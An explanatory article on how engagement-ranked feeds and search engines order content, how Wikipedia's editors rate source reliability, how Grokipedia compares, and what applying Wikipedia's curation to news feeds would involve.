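# Recommendation algorithms that promote reliable information, with Wikipedia's curation as a model

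## How feeds and search engines rank content

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as social media posts or suggested videos. Most large ones use engagement ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, like, comment or share. Researchers and some platforms have also tried ranking partly by how reliable the information is. Wikipedia offers a possible model, because its volunteer editors have argued for years about which publications its articles may cite, and they publish their decisions. Applying that practice to feeds, search engines and AI chatbots would mean changing ranking systems built for another purpose.

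### From candidate posts to a finished feed

Platforms differ in detail but share a basic design. The system selects candidate items from a very large pool, ranks them, and assembles a feed from the ranked list. Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, compared five social media platforms and found this sequence in each.

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to examine because it has published much of its code, first in March 2023 and more fully in August 2026. The later release included the weight given to each user action, according to a TechCrunch story reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it published, so what follows describes the design as X presents it.

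When a user opens X, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and uses a machine-learning model to retrieve others from the rest of the platform, according to X's documentation. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand. The system keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35. It keeps the extra 15 because a separate visibility check, which covers things like spam, removes some posts after ranking.

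Next, a model makes about sixty predictions of the viewer's behaviour for each candidate post. It estimates how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, or mute or report it, and how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at it. None of these predictions is about whether the post is true.

### The engagement formula

The system then turns the predictions into one number:

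score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

Social Media Today listed the main weights that X published in August 2026. A like counts 0.5, a repost about 1, a reply or quote about 5, and copying the post's link about 20. Negative actions count much more heavily, at −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. The table applies some of these weights to one post and one viewer, using probabilities invented for illustration.

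| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | +0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | +0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.5% | +0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| **Score** | | | **0.140** |

If the predicted probability that this viewer would reply were 6% instead of 3%, the score would roughly double, to 0.290. The increase would be the same whether the reply was a thank-you or an angry rebuttal.

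The formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. That chance is usually tiny, so its weight has to be large to affect the ranking. A claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing 234 by 0.5, misread the weights as applying to those past totals.

After adding up the score, the system makes several adjustments. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score, so the post above would drop to 0.105 if it came from one. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a third keeps 43.75%. The system also spreads out similar posts and may boost one post from a little-known author. It inserts advertisements last, and may reorder ordinary posts so that the ads appear next to suitable ones.

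*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting what a user will do from deciding how much each action is worth. The prediction can be more or less accurate, while the worth of each action is the platform's judgement. X has changed that judgement more than once; a reply counted for 13.5 in 2023 and counts for 5 now. A platform could also add a term for reliability to the sum it uses to rank posts.

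The Knight researchers describe engagement as a proxy. Platforms say they want to show people what interests them, but as far as the researchers know, none asks users after every item whether they liked it. Likes, comments and viewing time are plentiful and free to collect, and they also indicate the attention that platforms sell. YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the view, which rewards long sessions, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action such as a click. Some platforms also use other evidence. YouTube, for instance, combines predicted watch time with an estimate of how much the viewer will value the video.

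### Search starts from a query

A search engine uses similar techniques, but its user states a need, such as the side effects of a drug or the closing time of a museum. The engine searches an index of pages it has already collected for those that match the words or meaning of the query. It then ranks the matches using signs of quality, such as links from other sites, and evidence of what earlier searchers found useful.

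Relevance comes first in search, because a reliable page about the wrong drug is no help. Quality ranking can therefore only work with the pages that the query brings in. If someone types a phrase that appears mostly on conspiracy sites, the engine may have nothing better to move up. A feed has no query, so it has more freedom to choose among subjects but less information for deciding what would count as a good result. Order matters in both settings. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the order of search results can influence people's behaviour and political beliefs.

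### What people click, what they want and what is accurate

Engagement ranking treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the study collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated the tweets in mixed order, reporting what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

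Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). But they valued its political picks less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those picks also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and across the whole feed the algorithm chose tweets with more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so people's behaviour did not match their stated preferences, at least on politics.

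Similarly, a later study of 715 American X users found that X was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's stated values than posts in line with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers traced much of this to replies, which people often write to posts they dislike. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on the feed, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The data date from autumn 2024. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics that X had since raised the weight on replies to friends' posts and that "ragebait" had fallen by an order of magnitude. Bier described the change as a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 points to the usual 5 for replies to original posts between people who follow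 each other, a fourfold increase.

Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by what people say they want, re-ordering each person's roughly twenty tweets according to that person's own answers. This made the feed less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, that problem largely went away. Twenty tweets is a small pool, and the engagement algorithm chose half of it, so a real platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result.

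Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see a tweet but not whether they thought it was true, and people can want posts that are false. Sharing doesn't reveal much about accuracy either. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which the credibility of a news story had little effect on whether people shared it.

The kind of engagement a post gets may be a weak signal of its reliability. Li and Gao compared tweets from the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% on tweets linking to high-credibility ones. They interpret replies as a sign of thought. The Stanford-led study gives reason to doubt this, since many replies are arguments, and a reply can take time to write and still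 be angry. Li and Gao also simulated the feed with 2,083 combinations of ranking weights, and 74.3% of them widened low-credibility content's relative advantage.

### Rating sources and rating items

Studying or changing how feeds and search engines rank content by reliability requires a way to measure it. Reliability here means how often a source's factual claims are accurate and how well it checks and corrects them. A source rating gives the same reliability score to everything an outlet or web domain publishes. An item rating applies to a single article, post or video, regardless of who published it.

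At NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, trained journalists score each site on nine criteria. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that these ratings measure the credibility of the source, not the accuracy of any single article. A rating can therefore mislead when a careful newspaper prints a false story or a junk site prints a true one.

Source ratings are practical because a feed has to rank a post within moments of its appearance, before any fact-checker has looked at it, and the site it links to already has a rating. But many posts don't link to a rated site. In Li and Gao's collection of 40 million election tweets, only about 2.2% linked to a site on either of their two lists, one of low-credibility sources and one of high-credibility sources. The rest were mostly conversation, with no link to rate.

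### Does engagement ranking favour unreliable sources?

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful audits, though its result depends on the choice of denominator. During the US midterm elections of November 2022, 18 automated accounts each recorded the first 50 tweets in their algorithmic feed and the first 50 in their chronological feed twice a day. The researchers then looked for links to domains on the Iffy Index, a public list of unreliable sources.

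| Political lean of accounts followed | Feed | Unreliable links, as share of all tweets | Unreliable links, as share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Chronological | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Left | Algorithmic | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Neutral | Chronological | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Neutral | Algorithmic | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Right | Chronological | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| Right | Algorithmic | 0.7% | 29.3% |

The algorithm showed fewer unreliable links to everyone, mainly because it showed fewer links of any kind. Adding up the counts, links appeared in about 21% of chronological tweets and under 4% of algorithmic ones. Among the links that remained, the unreliable share was higher for left-leaning and neutral accounts. (For the left-leaning accounts this rests on just 14 unreliable links out of 157.)

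The share of all tweets seems the better measure of a user's exposure. But a source list cannot be used to detect false claims in tweets without links, which the algorithm promoted more. Duskin and colleagues therefore also searched for 135 known election rumours in tweets with or without links. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw at least one of these rumours in 14% of chronological sessions and 28% of algorithmic ones. The difference was not significant for the other accounts.

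The audit's accounts never liked or replied to anything, so the algorithm had no engagement history to learn from, and the audit dates from November 2022, before major changes to the platform. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that the algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing the two feeds doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

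Other evidence is mixed. Duskin and colleagues describe one earlier Twitter study in which the algorithm showed less news but from slightly more trustworthy sources, and another in which both major news brands and junk sites gained exposure. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm demoted posts by traditional media. In Li and Gao's 2024 data, original tweets linking to low-credibility sites received on average about a third as many views as those linking to high-credibility sites, though differences in the posting accounts' audiences may explain much of the gap. Overall, the evidence gives little support to the claim that engagement ranking always promotes unreliable sources or to the claim that it filters them out.

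Unreliable links were rare even during an election, appearing in about 0.8% of algorithmic tweets and 2.9% of chronological ones across all 18 accounts. They were similarly rare in what people posted, with 0.82% of tweets in Li and Gao's collection about the 2024 election linking to low-credibility sites. But exposure was uneven. At least one unreliable link appeared in 92.5% of chronological sessions for accounts with right-leaning networks, against 28.75% for those with left-leaning networks. Ranking by reliability would therefore change little for many users and a good deal for some.

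### What "public interest" adds

A platform could serve each user's considered wishes perfectly and still ignore how what one person reads affects others. Someone who believes a false rumour about polling hours may pass it to neighbours who had no say in the ranking and who then miss the vote. Ranking in the public interest means counting such effects as well as the user's wishes.

Platforms already consider a post's effect on other people, but only narrowly. The Knight researchers note that Facebook's ranking considers how much engagement a post would draw from others if the user reshared it. This leaves out whether those people end up better informed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues that engagement signals may favour particular individualistic values even though nobody wrote those values into the system. A reliability score would introduce a value openly.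 It would sometimes push down a post that a user both clicks on and says they want, so it matters a lot who does the scoring.

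## How Wikipedia decides which information is reliable

Wikipedia's volunteers usually judge reliability without being experts on the subject. Anyone can edit most articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts the site, leaves decisions about content to the editors. Bruckman (2021), in *Should You Believe Wikipedia?*, points out that everyone faces a version of this difficulty. Most people who accept climate change, and most who reject it, have never studied the science. They rely on sources they trust, so they have to decide which sources to choose. Under Wikipedia's rules, many arguments about whether a claim is true therefore become arguments about who has published it.

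### The content rules

Wikipedia's verifiability policy allows only material that readers can trace to a reliable, published source. An editor who knows something to be true still has to wait until such a source publishes it. Quotations, and any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need an inline citation, a footnote attached to the statement. The source has to support the statement explicitly, and a surprising claim needs several good sources.

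Wikipedia's policy defines a reliable source as one with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Editors use "source" to mean the work, its author, the publication or the publisher, and all of these can affect reliability. Wikipedia's judgements therefore combine ratings of sources with ratings of individual items. A respected newspaper may be good enough for an election result but a poor choice for a medical claim, where editors prefer peer-reviewed research.

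The rule against original research forbids editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. If one source reports a mayor's promise to build a library, and another reports that the council later cut the library budget, an editor can't write that the mayor broke the promise unless a published source has drawn that conclusion.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires articles to represent the significant views found in reliable sources, roughly in proportion to how prominent each view is. Editors can leave out views held by a tiny minority. The sources don't have to be neutral themselves. But because editors weigh only the views that appear in reliable sources, judging an outlet unreliable also reduces the weight of any view that appears mainly there, and much of the political argument about Wikipedia stems from this effect.

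### From a single edit to a formal ruling

If an editor adds an uncited claim to a living actor's biography that the actor once walked off a film set, Wikipedia's policy calls for its immediate removal because it is contentious and concerns a living person. For most other unsourced statements, another editor could add a "citation needed" tag and wait. Anyone who wants to restore the claim must supply a source. According to Wikipedia's verifiability challenges page, this applies even if they are sure the remover is wrong, but editors may not remove unsourced text in bad faith.

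Suppose the first editor restores the claim with a link to the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. Anyone who removes it again has to name a specific problem, for example that the newspaper is unreliable or that the story doesn't support the sentence. The page history keeps each version, so outsiders can see who changed what. The editors take the dispute to the article's talk page, where others can join in. Good sourcing doesn't guarantee a fact a place in the article, and the person who wants to include it has to get others to agree that it belongs.

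If the editors disagree about whether the newspaper is reliable, they can take the question to the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum for discussing sources. When the same source keeps causing disputes, someone can open a request for comment, a formal discussion that any editor can join. An experienced editor then reads the arguments and writes up the consensus.

In February 2017 a formal discussion of this kind ended with a ban on citing the *Daily Mail* in most cases. According to *Perennial sources list*, Wikipedia's article on its source ratings, supporters of the ban cited the paper's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The *Mail* contested the decision. An editorial in *The Times* suggested that Wikipedia's editors disliked the *Mail*'s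 opinions more than they cared about accuracy. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defended the editors and said the *Mail* ran untrue stories. Editors reaffirmed the ban in 2018 and extended it to *The Mail on Sunday* in November 2020. They can still cite the *Mail* for what it says about itself, but the story about the actor would now need a better source.

### The perennial sources list

Editors started the perennial sources list in 2018 to record the outcome of disputes that kept coming back. It has five categories.

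| Category | How editors may use the source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally acceptable for factual claims | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | Depends on the claim, or editors have not agreed | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoided, and never used for facts about living people | *The Daily Wire*, Daily Kos, Amazon user reviews |
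| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for things like uncontroversial self-descriptions | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats, *The Epoch Times* |
| Blacklisted | The software rejects any edit that links to it | The Points Guy, Natural News |

Blacklisting is mainly a defence against spam, according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources. An editor who tries to link to a blacklisted site gets an error message, but can still link to a deprecated site, leaving other editors to find and remove the link. Some sites, such as Breitbart News and Infowars, are both deprecated and blacklisted.

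Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* page is an index of editors' discussions about sources, and its instructions refer editors in doubt to the original discussions. Many of its ratings depend on the subject or the date. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, are undecided about the two years after a new owner took over, and rate it as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. In 2010 they decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. They withdrew that rating for politics and science in July 2020, settled on "marginally reliable" for those subjects in 2022, and had moved to "generally unreliable" by June 2024. The ratings do not cover Fox's local stations.

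The list is short. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) counted 356 web domains on it in September 2021, and *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) counted 880 in late 2025. It also applies only to the English edition. Bulgarian Wikipedia has a filter with 588 sites that its editors consider unreliable, according to *Tackling Disinformation Online with Media Literacy by Design and Community-Centred Platform Regulation* (Ivanova). Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on the Iranian state media that English editors have deprecated.

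### Do the rules improve articles?

Readers do little of the checking themselves. Baigutanova and colleagues cite research in which only 0.3% of page visitors clicked on a citation. To see how well editors were doing the job, the team analysed about 3.2 million revisions of 20,000 random articles and 23.8 million revisions of the 10,000 most viewed, covering 2010 to 2020. A machine-learning model picked out the sentences that needed a citation. The researchers then calculated two scores for each revision:

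reference need = sentences that need a citation and lack one ÷ all sentences that need one

reference risk = citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources ÷ all citations

Average reference need fell about 20 percentage points over the decade, and by the end more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout. It began to fall in 2018, the year the list appeared, for random articles, but in 2016 for the most viewed ones, so the list can't explain the whole decline.

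Baigutanova and colleagues also found that bad references survived a median of 146 days in the year before editors deprecated or blacklisted the source and 45 days in the year after. (Other researchers have used survival on Wikipedia to score sources automatically.) The share of articles citing any of the 54 deprecated or blacklisted domains fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing a domain on a much longer outside list of dubious sites stayed at 0.65%, so editors seem to have removed mainly references to sources on their own list.

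This finding is good evidence that listing a source speeds up its removal, though the study had no comparison group of similar sources that editors left unlisted. The main result leaves out the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* because editors were still arguing about their status. The risk score uses Wikipedia's own list, so it misses any bad source that editors haven't yet discussed, and Baigutanova and colleagues call it a lower bound.

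An article with good references can still be lopsided if all its editors share the same politics. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied whether political disagreement among editors makes articles better or worse. Using every edit to English Wikipedia up to December 2016, they scored editors from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how much text each had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They defined a team's polarisation as the variance of its members' scores, which is high when committed liberals and committed conservatives work on the same article. They measured article quality with a model, built by Wikimedia staff, that predicts the grade an article would get on Wikipedia's own scale.

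More polarised teams of editors produced better articles, after adjustment for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Each additional unit of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles on social issues and science. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, though, and if the model used the same scale, an increase of that size would multiply the odds by about 1.12.

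The talk pages offer a possible explanation. Polarised teams argued at greater length but with fewer toxic comments, and they cited Wikipedia's policies more often. The most polarised third of teams covered a 5.6% narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third and used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary, which is consistent with people arguing over a few points in different terms. However, the political scores are rough, since they correlated at only 0.35 with party identification among the 28 American editors with usable survey answers. Editors also choose which articles to work on, and the quality model doesn't check facts.

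The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that English Wikipedia became much tougher on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories largely because editors settled on a new reading of ambiguous rules. Under those rules, a neutral article on a fringe theory could treat both sides equally, or it could call the theory false because reliable sources do. Supporters of the second reading won early disputes. Many of their opponents became discouraged and left or were forced out, and each departure made the next dispute easier to win. *Perennial sources list* connects the source ratings to this process and quotes Steinsson's view that the resulting content has "the perception of a liberal bent in U.S. politics".

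Steinsson defined the losing camp to include editors who were more supportive of conservatism, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. If strict sourcing drives away many editors on one political side, it may improve articles now but gradually remove the disagreement that Shi and colleagues found also improves them.

### Capture and gaps

Wikipedia editions that run on the same software can turn out very differently. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and gave its history articles a far-right slant. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, whose editors can largely read one another's languages.

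The researchers proposed, in Ivanova's summary, that capture happened because three conditions came together. The Croatian edition was a valuable target for anyone who wanted to spread propaganda, its administration was not very open in the early years, and its editors preferred personal and informal arrangements to formal procedures. The Serbian edition's editors were politically divided, which the researchers count as a strength, citing Shi and colleagues. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only four cases, but it suggests that a platform copying Wikipedia's source rules would also need Wikipedia's safeguards against a small group taking over.

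English Wikipedia has far more editors, but a few determined people can still dominate a specialised subject. In 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein accused a group of editors of distorting articles on the Holocaust in Poland for years by playing down Polish antisemitism and exaggerating Polish efforts to rescue Jews. They said the editors had relied on weak sources and worn down opponents. Some of the accused editors rejected the charges. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel elected by editors, took up the case and barred some editors from the subject. The committee rules on editors' conduct, not on what articles should say, so any correction of the history was left to volunteers with enough specialist knowledge.

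Under Wikipedia's rules, a topic with no reliable, independent sources should not have an article, so the site tends to miss topics that newspapers and universities overlook. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, cite an argument that bias on the site stems partly from its editors, who are mostly Western, young, white and male, and who often cite authors like themselves. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that most Wikipedia citations go to sources that the site's source list doesn't rate. An outlet gets onto the list because editors have argued about it repeatedly, so famous and controversial outlets are much more likely to have a rating than small local ones.

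### Charges of political bias

Conservatives in the United States have complained about the source ratings since at least 2019, when editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, including *The Epoch Times* and One America News Network. The complaints intensified in 2025. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, called the list of ratings a blacklist biased against conservative media. The *New York Post*, which editors rate as generally unreliable outside entertainment news, cited the group in an editorial urging technology companies to block Wikipedia. That autumn, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger attacked the site's treatment of conservative sources on Tucker Carlson's programme, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about political bias.

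Defenders of Wikipedia's perennial sources list reply that it isn't one-sided. It treats the left-wing site Occupy Democrats the same way as the *Daily Mail* and rates the left-wing Daily Kos as generally unreliable. It rates *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*, which both have conservative opinion pages, as generally reliable. Defenders add that editors treat bias and reliability as separate questions, as they did with Fox News in 2010, and that anyone can read the archived debates. Critics answer that nobody knows who the volunteer editors are or how they are vetted.

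Comparing the ratings of liberal and conservative outlets with similar records of error would test for political bias better than counting how many of each are on the list. A count can't settle the question, because outlets on one side may publish more false stories.

Some disputes over sources do not divide left from right. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months debating the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that tracks antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and generally reliable on other subjects. For the unreliable rating, they cited misinformation that the ADL had not retracted and said it often treated criticism of Israel's government as antisemitic. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 organisations joined the criticism. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not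 intervene in source ratings. Stephen Harrison, who writes about Wikipedia for *Slate*, noted that headlines had wrongly suggested a complete ban, but agreed that the community could explain such decisions better.

Vlahos and colleagues asked four AI models to rate the neutrality of Wikipedia articles about 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world, on a five-point scale from strongly biased against to strongly biased in favour. They compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. The models rated the articles as biased 29.7% of the time, more often in the politician's favour than against, and the favourable ratings leaned towards socially liberal politicians. An earlier study they cite found that Wikipedia linked right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative language than left-of-centre ones.

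Some evidence supports the complaint that Wikipedia has a liberal tilt, but the measured size of the tilt depends heavily on which AI model rates the articles. Across Wikipedia and its rival Grokipedia combined, the Chinese model DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral, while Anthropic's Claude rated only 25% neutral. Most such models lean left in published tests, so their ratings could hide a liberal tilt in the articles. A tilt could also come from the editors' wording or from the press coverage they summarise, so these results don't show that the source list is the cause.

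### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without a community

Elon Musk, who had called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda", launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, writes the text and chooses the sources. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Comparing the two sites gives some idea of what Wikipedia's editors contribute, but the absence of a community can't explain every difference, because xAI's aims and instructions to the model also differ from Wikipedia's.

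Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of Grokipedia in its first days and matched its articles to Wikipedia's. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, but the two sites' sources differed in reliability, as judged by Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

| Rating on Wikipedia's list | Share of Wikipedia citations | Share of Grokipedia citations |
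|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

At least one source blacklisted by Wikipedia appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia articles. Part of that gap exists because Grokipedia's articles were longer and had about twice as many citations, which gave them more chances to include a blacklisted source. Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list is also hardly neutral, and Triedman does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the Wikimedia Foundation. But Wikipedia also did better on a separate set of scores that combines several expert ratings of news sites. Sources in the upper range of those scores made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

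Grokipedia also contained 1,050 links to conversations between users and the Grok chatbot. Its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited a conversation that began with a user asking for "some dirt" and that Grok had described as partly speculative. A Wikipedia editor could have removed that citation immediately. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta, who studies online manipulation, describes being the subject of a similar problem. Grokipedia's first entry on DiResta falsely claimed that DiResta's research team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

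The differences in sourcing persisted after launch. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, updated October 2026) compared the September 2026 versions of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia had 21.8. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of academic citations was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia. User-generated material, such as tweets and personal blogs, had 4.9 times as large a share on Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains, but they classified whole domains, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work. Neither approach shows whether the citations support the claims.

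Replacing the editors did not produce neutral articles either. Vlahos and colleagues used four models, including Grok, to rate Grokipedia and Wikipedia for bias. They found bias in 39% of the ratings of Grokipedia, about nine percentage points more than for Wikipedia. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and was harsher on social liberals. All four models rated it as more biased than Wikipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. The researchers had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own rule, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they left the definition out for a sample of 100 article pairs, about 86% of the ratings did not change.

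Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia articles with many references and those whose editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. Readers can follow these disputes on Wikipedia through an article's page history and talk page, while Grokipedia shows only the finished text and not how the disagreement was resolved.

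Corrections depend on the company as well. In the site's early months, Grok typically decided on a suggestion within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. They checked 34,519 articles that had received suggestions and found none accepted or rejected in the following three months, with 13,002 still waiting. The SpaceX article did not mention the company's June stock market listing, although several users had submitted it. An earlier rewrite of the site had also changed the public log so that some accepted suggestions appeared as rejected, even where the article still contained the correction. xAI had made no announcement, and users could not make the changes themselves.

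## Attempts to apply Wikipedia's method to news, feeds and search

Unlike Grokipedia, which is an encyclopedia without Wikipedia's community, other projects have used volunteers and open rules to produce news stories, social networks and search results. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales or the Wikimedia Foundation started most of them, and most either closed or stayed small. Some failed because an encyclopedia's methods didn't suit the new task. Others had more trouble with money, a shortage of users or how they were run.

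### From one shared article to a personal feed

Wikipedia has one article on each subject, so editors who disagree about a police shooting have to settle on a single text or keep fighting over it. On a social network, each of them can post a separate account, so they don't need to agree, and they can't edit one another's posts. A platform could ask users to rate posts and sources collectively instead of editing them. It could also attach a shared text to a disputed post, as X does with Community Notes, or direct readers to a single page about the event.

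Wikipedia's decisions about sources can take months, so they help a feed only if editors have made them in advance. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, English Wikipedia's editors had already agreed not to cite most Russian state media, as Kurek, Budak and Gilbert note in *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024). A platform can limit the spread of posts from unrated sources until someone has checked them, but that also delays true news.

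Wikipedia can't be the first to report a fact, because its rules require a published source. During the 2014 siege of the Lindt café in Sydney, a contributor in the Philippines started the article less than two hours after the gunman locked the doors, working from BBC News coverage, according to a press release on Newswise (2019). The first posts about such an event may come from a witness who has nothing to cite. A feed that applied Wikipedia's rule would demote the witness along with anyone inventing a story. The feed would need another kind of check, such as the poster's past record or a phone call from a reporter, and these take more skill and time than looking up a footnote.

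Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, so a reader who notices a mistake can correct it for all the others, and a critic can point to the exact sentence. Normally only the user sees a personalised feed, so its mistakes are much harder for others to find. A platform could still choose subjects to suit each user while using the same published reliability scores for everyone. Outsiders could then examine the scores without seeing anyone's feed.

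People also have different reasons for editing Wikipedia than for posting on social media. Articles carry no bylines, and most editors earn nothing from them, though some are promoting a cause or a company. A successful post can bring its author followers, customers or a share of advertising money. If ratings affected how many people saw a post, many authors would have a reason to recruit friends or create fake accounts to vote for them. Wikipedia deals with disruptive editors partly by limiting who can take part. On a few of the most disputed subjects, only accounts at least 30 days old with over 500 edits can change an article. A platform could set a similar threshold for voters, but it would then ignore useful votes from newcomers.

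### Wikipedia at the speed of news

Wikipedia's articles on current events show how well its method works for breaking news. *Hot off the Wiki* (Keegan, Gergle and Contractor, 2011) reconstructed its coverage of the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan's Tōhoku region on 11 March 2011. The Japanese edition had an article 11 minutes after the earthquake began. The English edition had one after 32 minutes, with citations to two official monitoring services. An editor soon proposed the English article for Wikipedia's front page, and 82 editors made 220 revisions in the 90 minutes before others approved it. News agencies had reported the earthquake within minutes, but *The New York Times* published its first full story 77 minutes after the English article appeared.

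Wikipedia can take much longer to cover less dramatic subjects. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2015) compared Wikipedia with *New York Times* articles from 2001 to 2007. Events usually appeared in Wikipedia soon after the newspaper reported them, but the timing for people, organisations and other subjects varied widely.

Keegan also studied seven articles on mass shootings and found that editors experienced with such articles tended to arrive late, so less experienced editors shaped the text in its first few hours, according to The Daily Dot. Those hours matter because readers also arrive quickly. The main English article on the Tōhoku disaster had more than 533,000 views on its first day.

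Each article then gets less attention from editors. By early April 2011 Wikipedia had 84 articles related to the disaster, 22 of them new. Keegan and colleagues found that fewer editors were looking after more articles and that the gaps between edits had become much less regular. To keep the death toll consistent across articles, editors put it in a template, a small page whose text other pages can display. One correction could then update every page that used the template.

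Sourcing seems to improve as an article develops. A dissertation summarised in The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, examined the article on the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. It covered two bursts of 500 revisions each, one during the first protests and one around the grand jury's decision not to indict the officer. The number of references per kilobyte of text rose steadily in both bursts, and editors made an average of 18.6 changes an hour in the first. Ten people made 58% of the edits, and more than half of the 601 contributors made only one.

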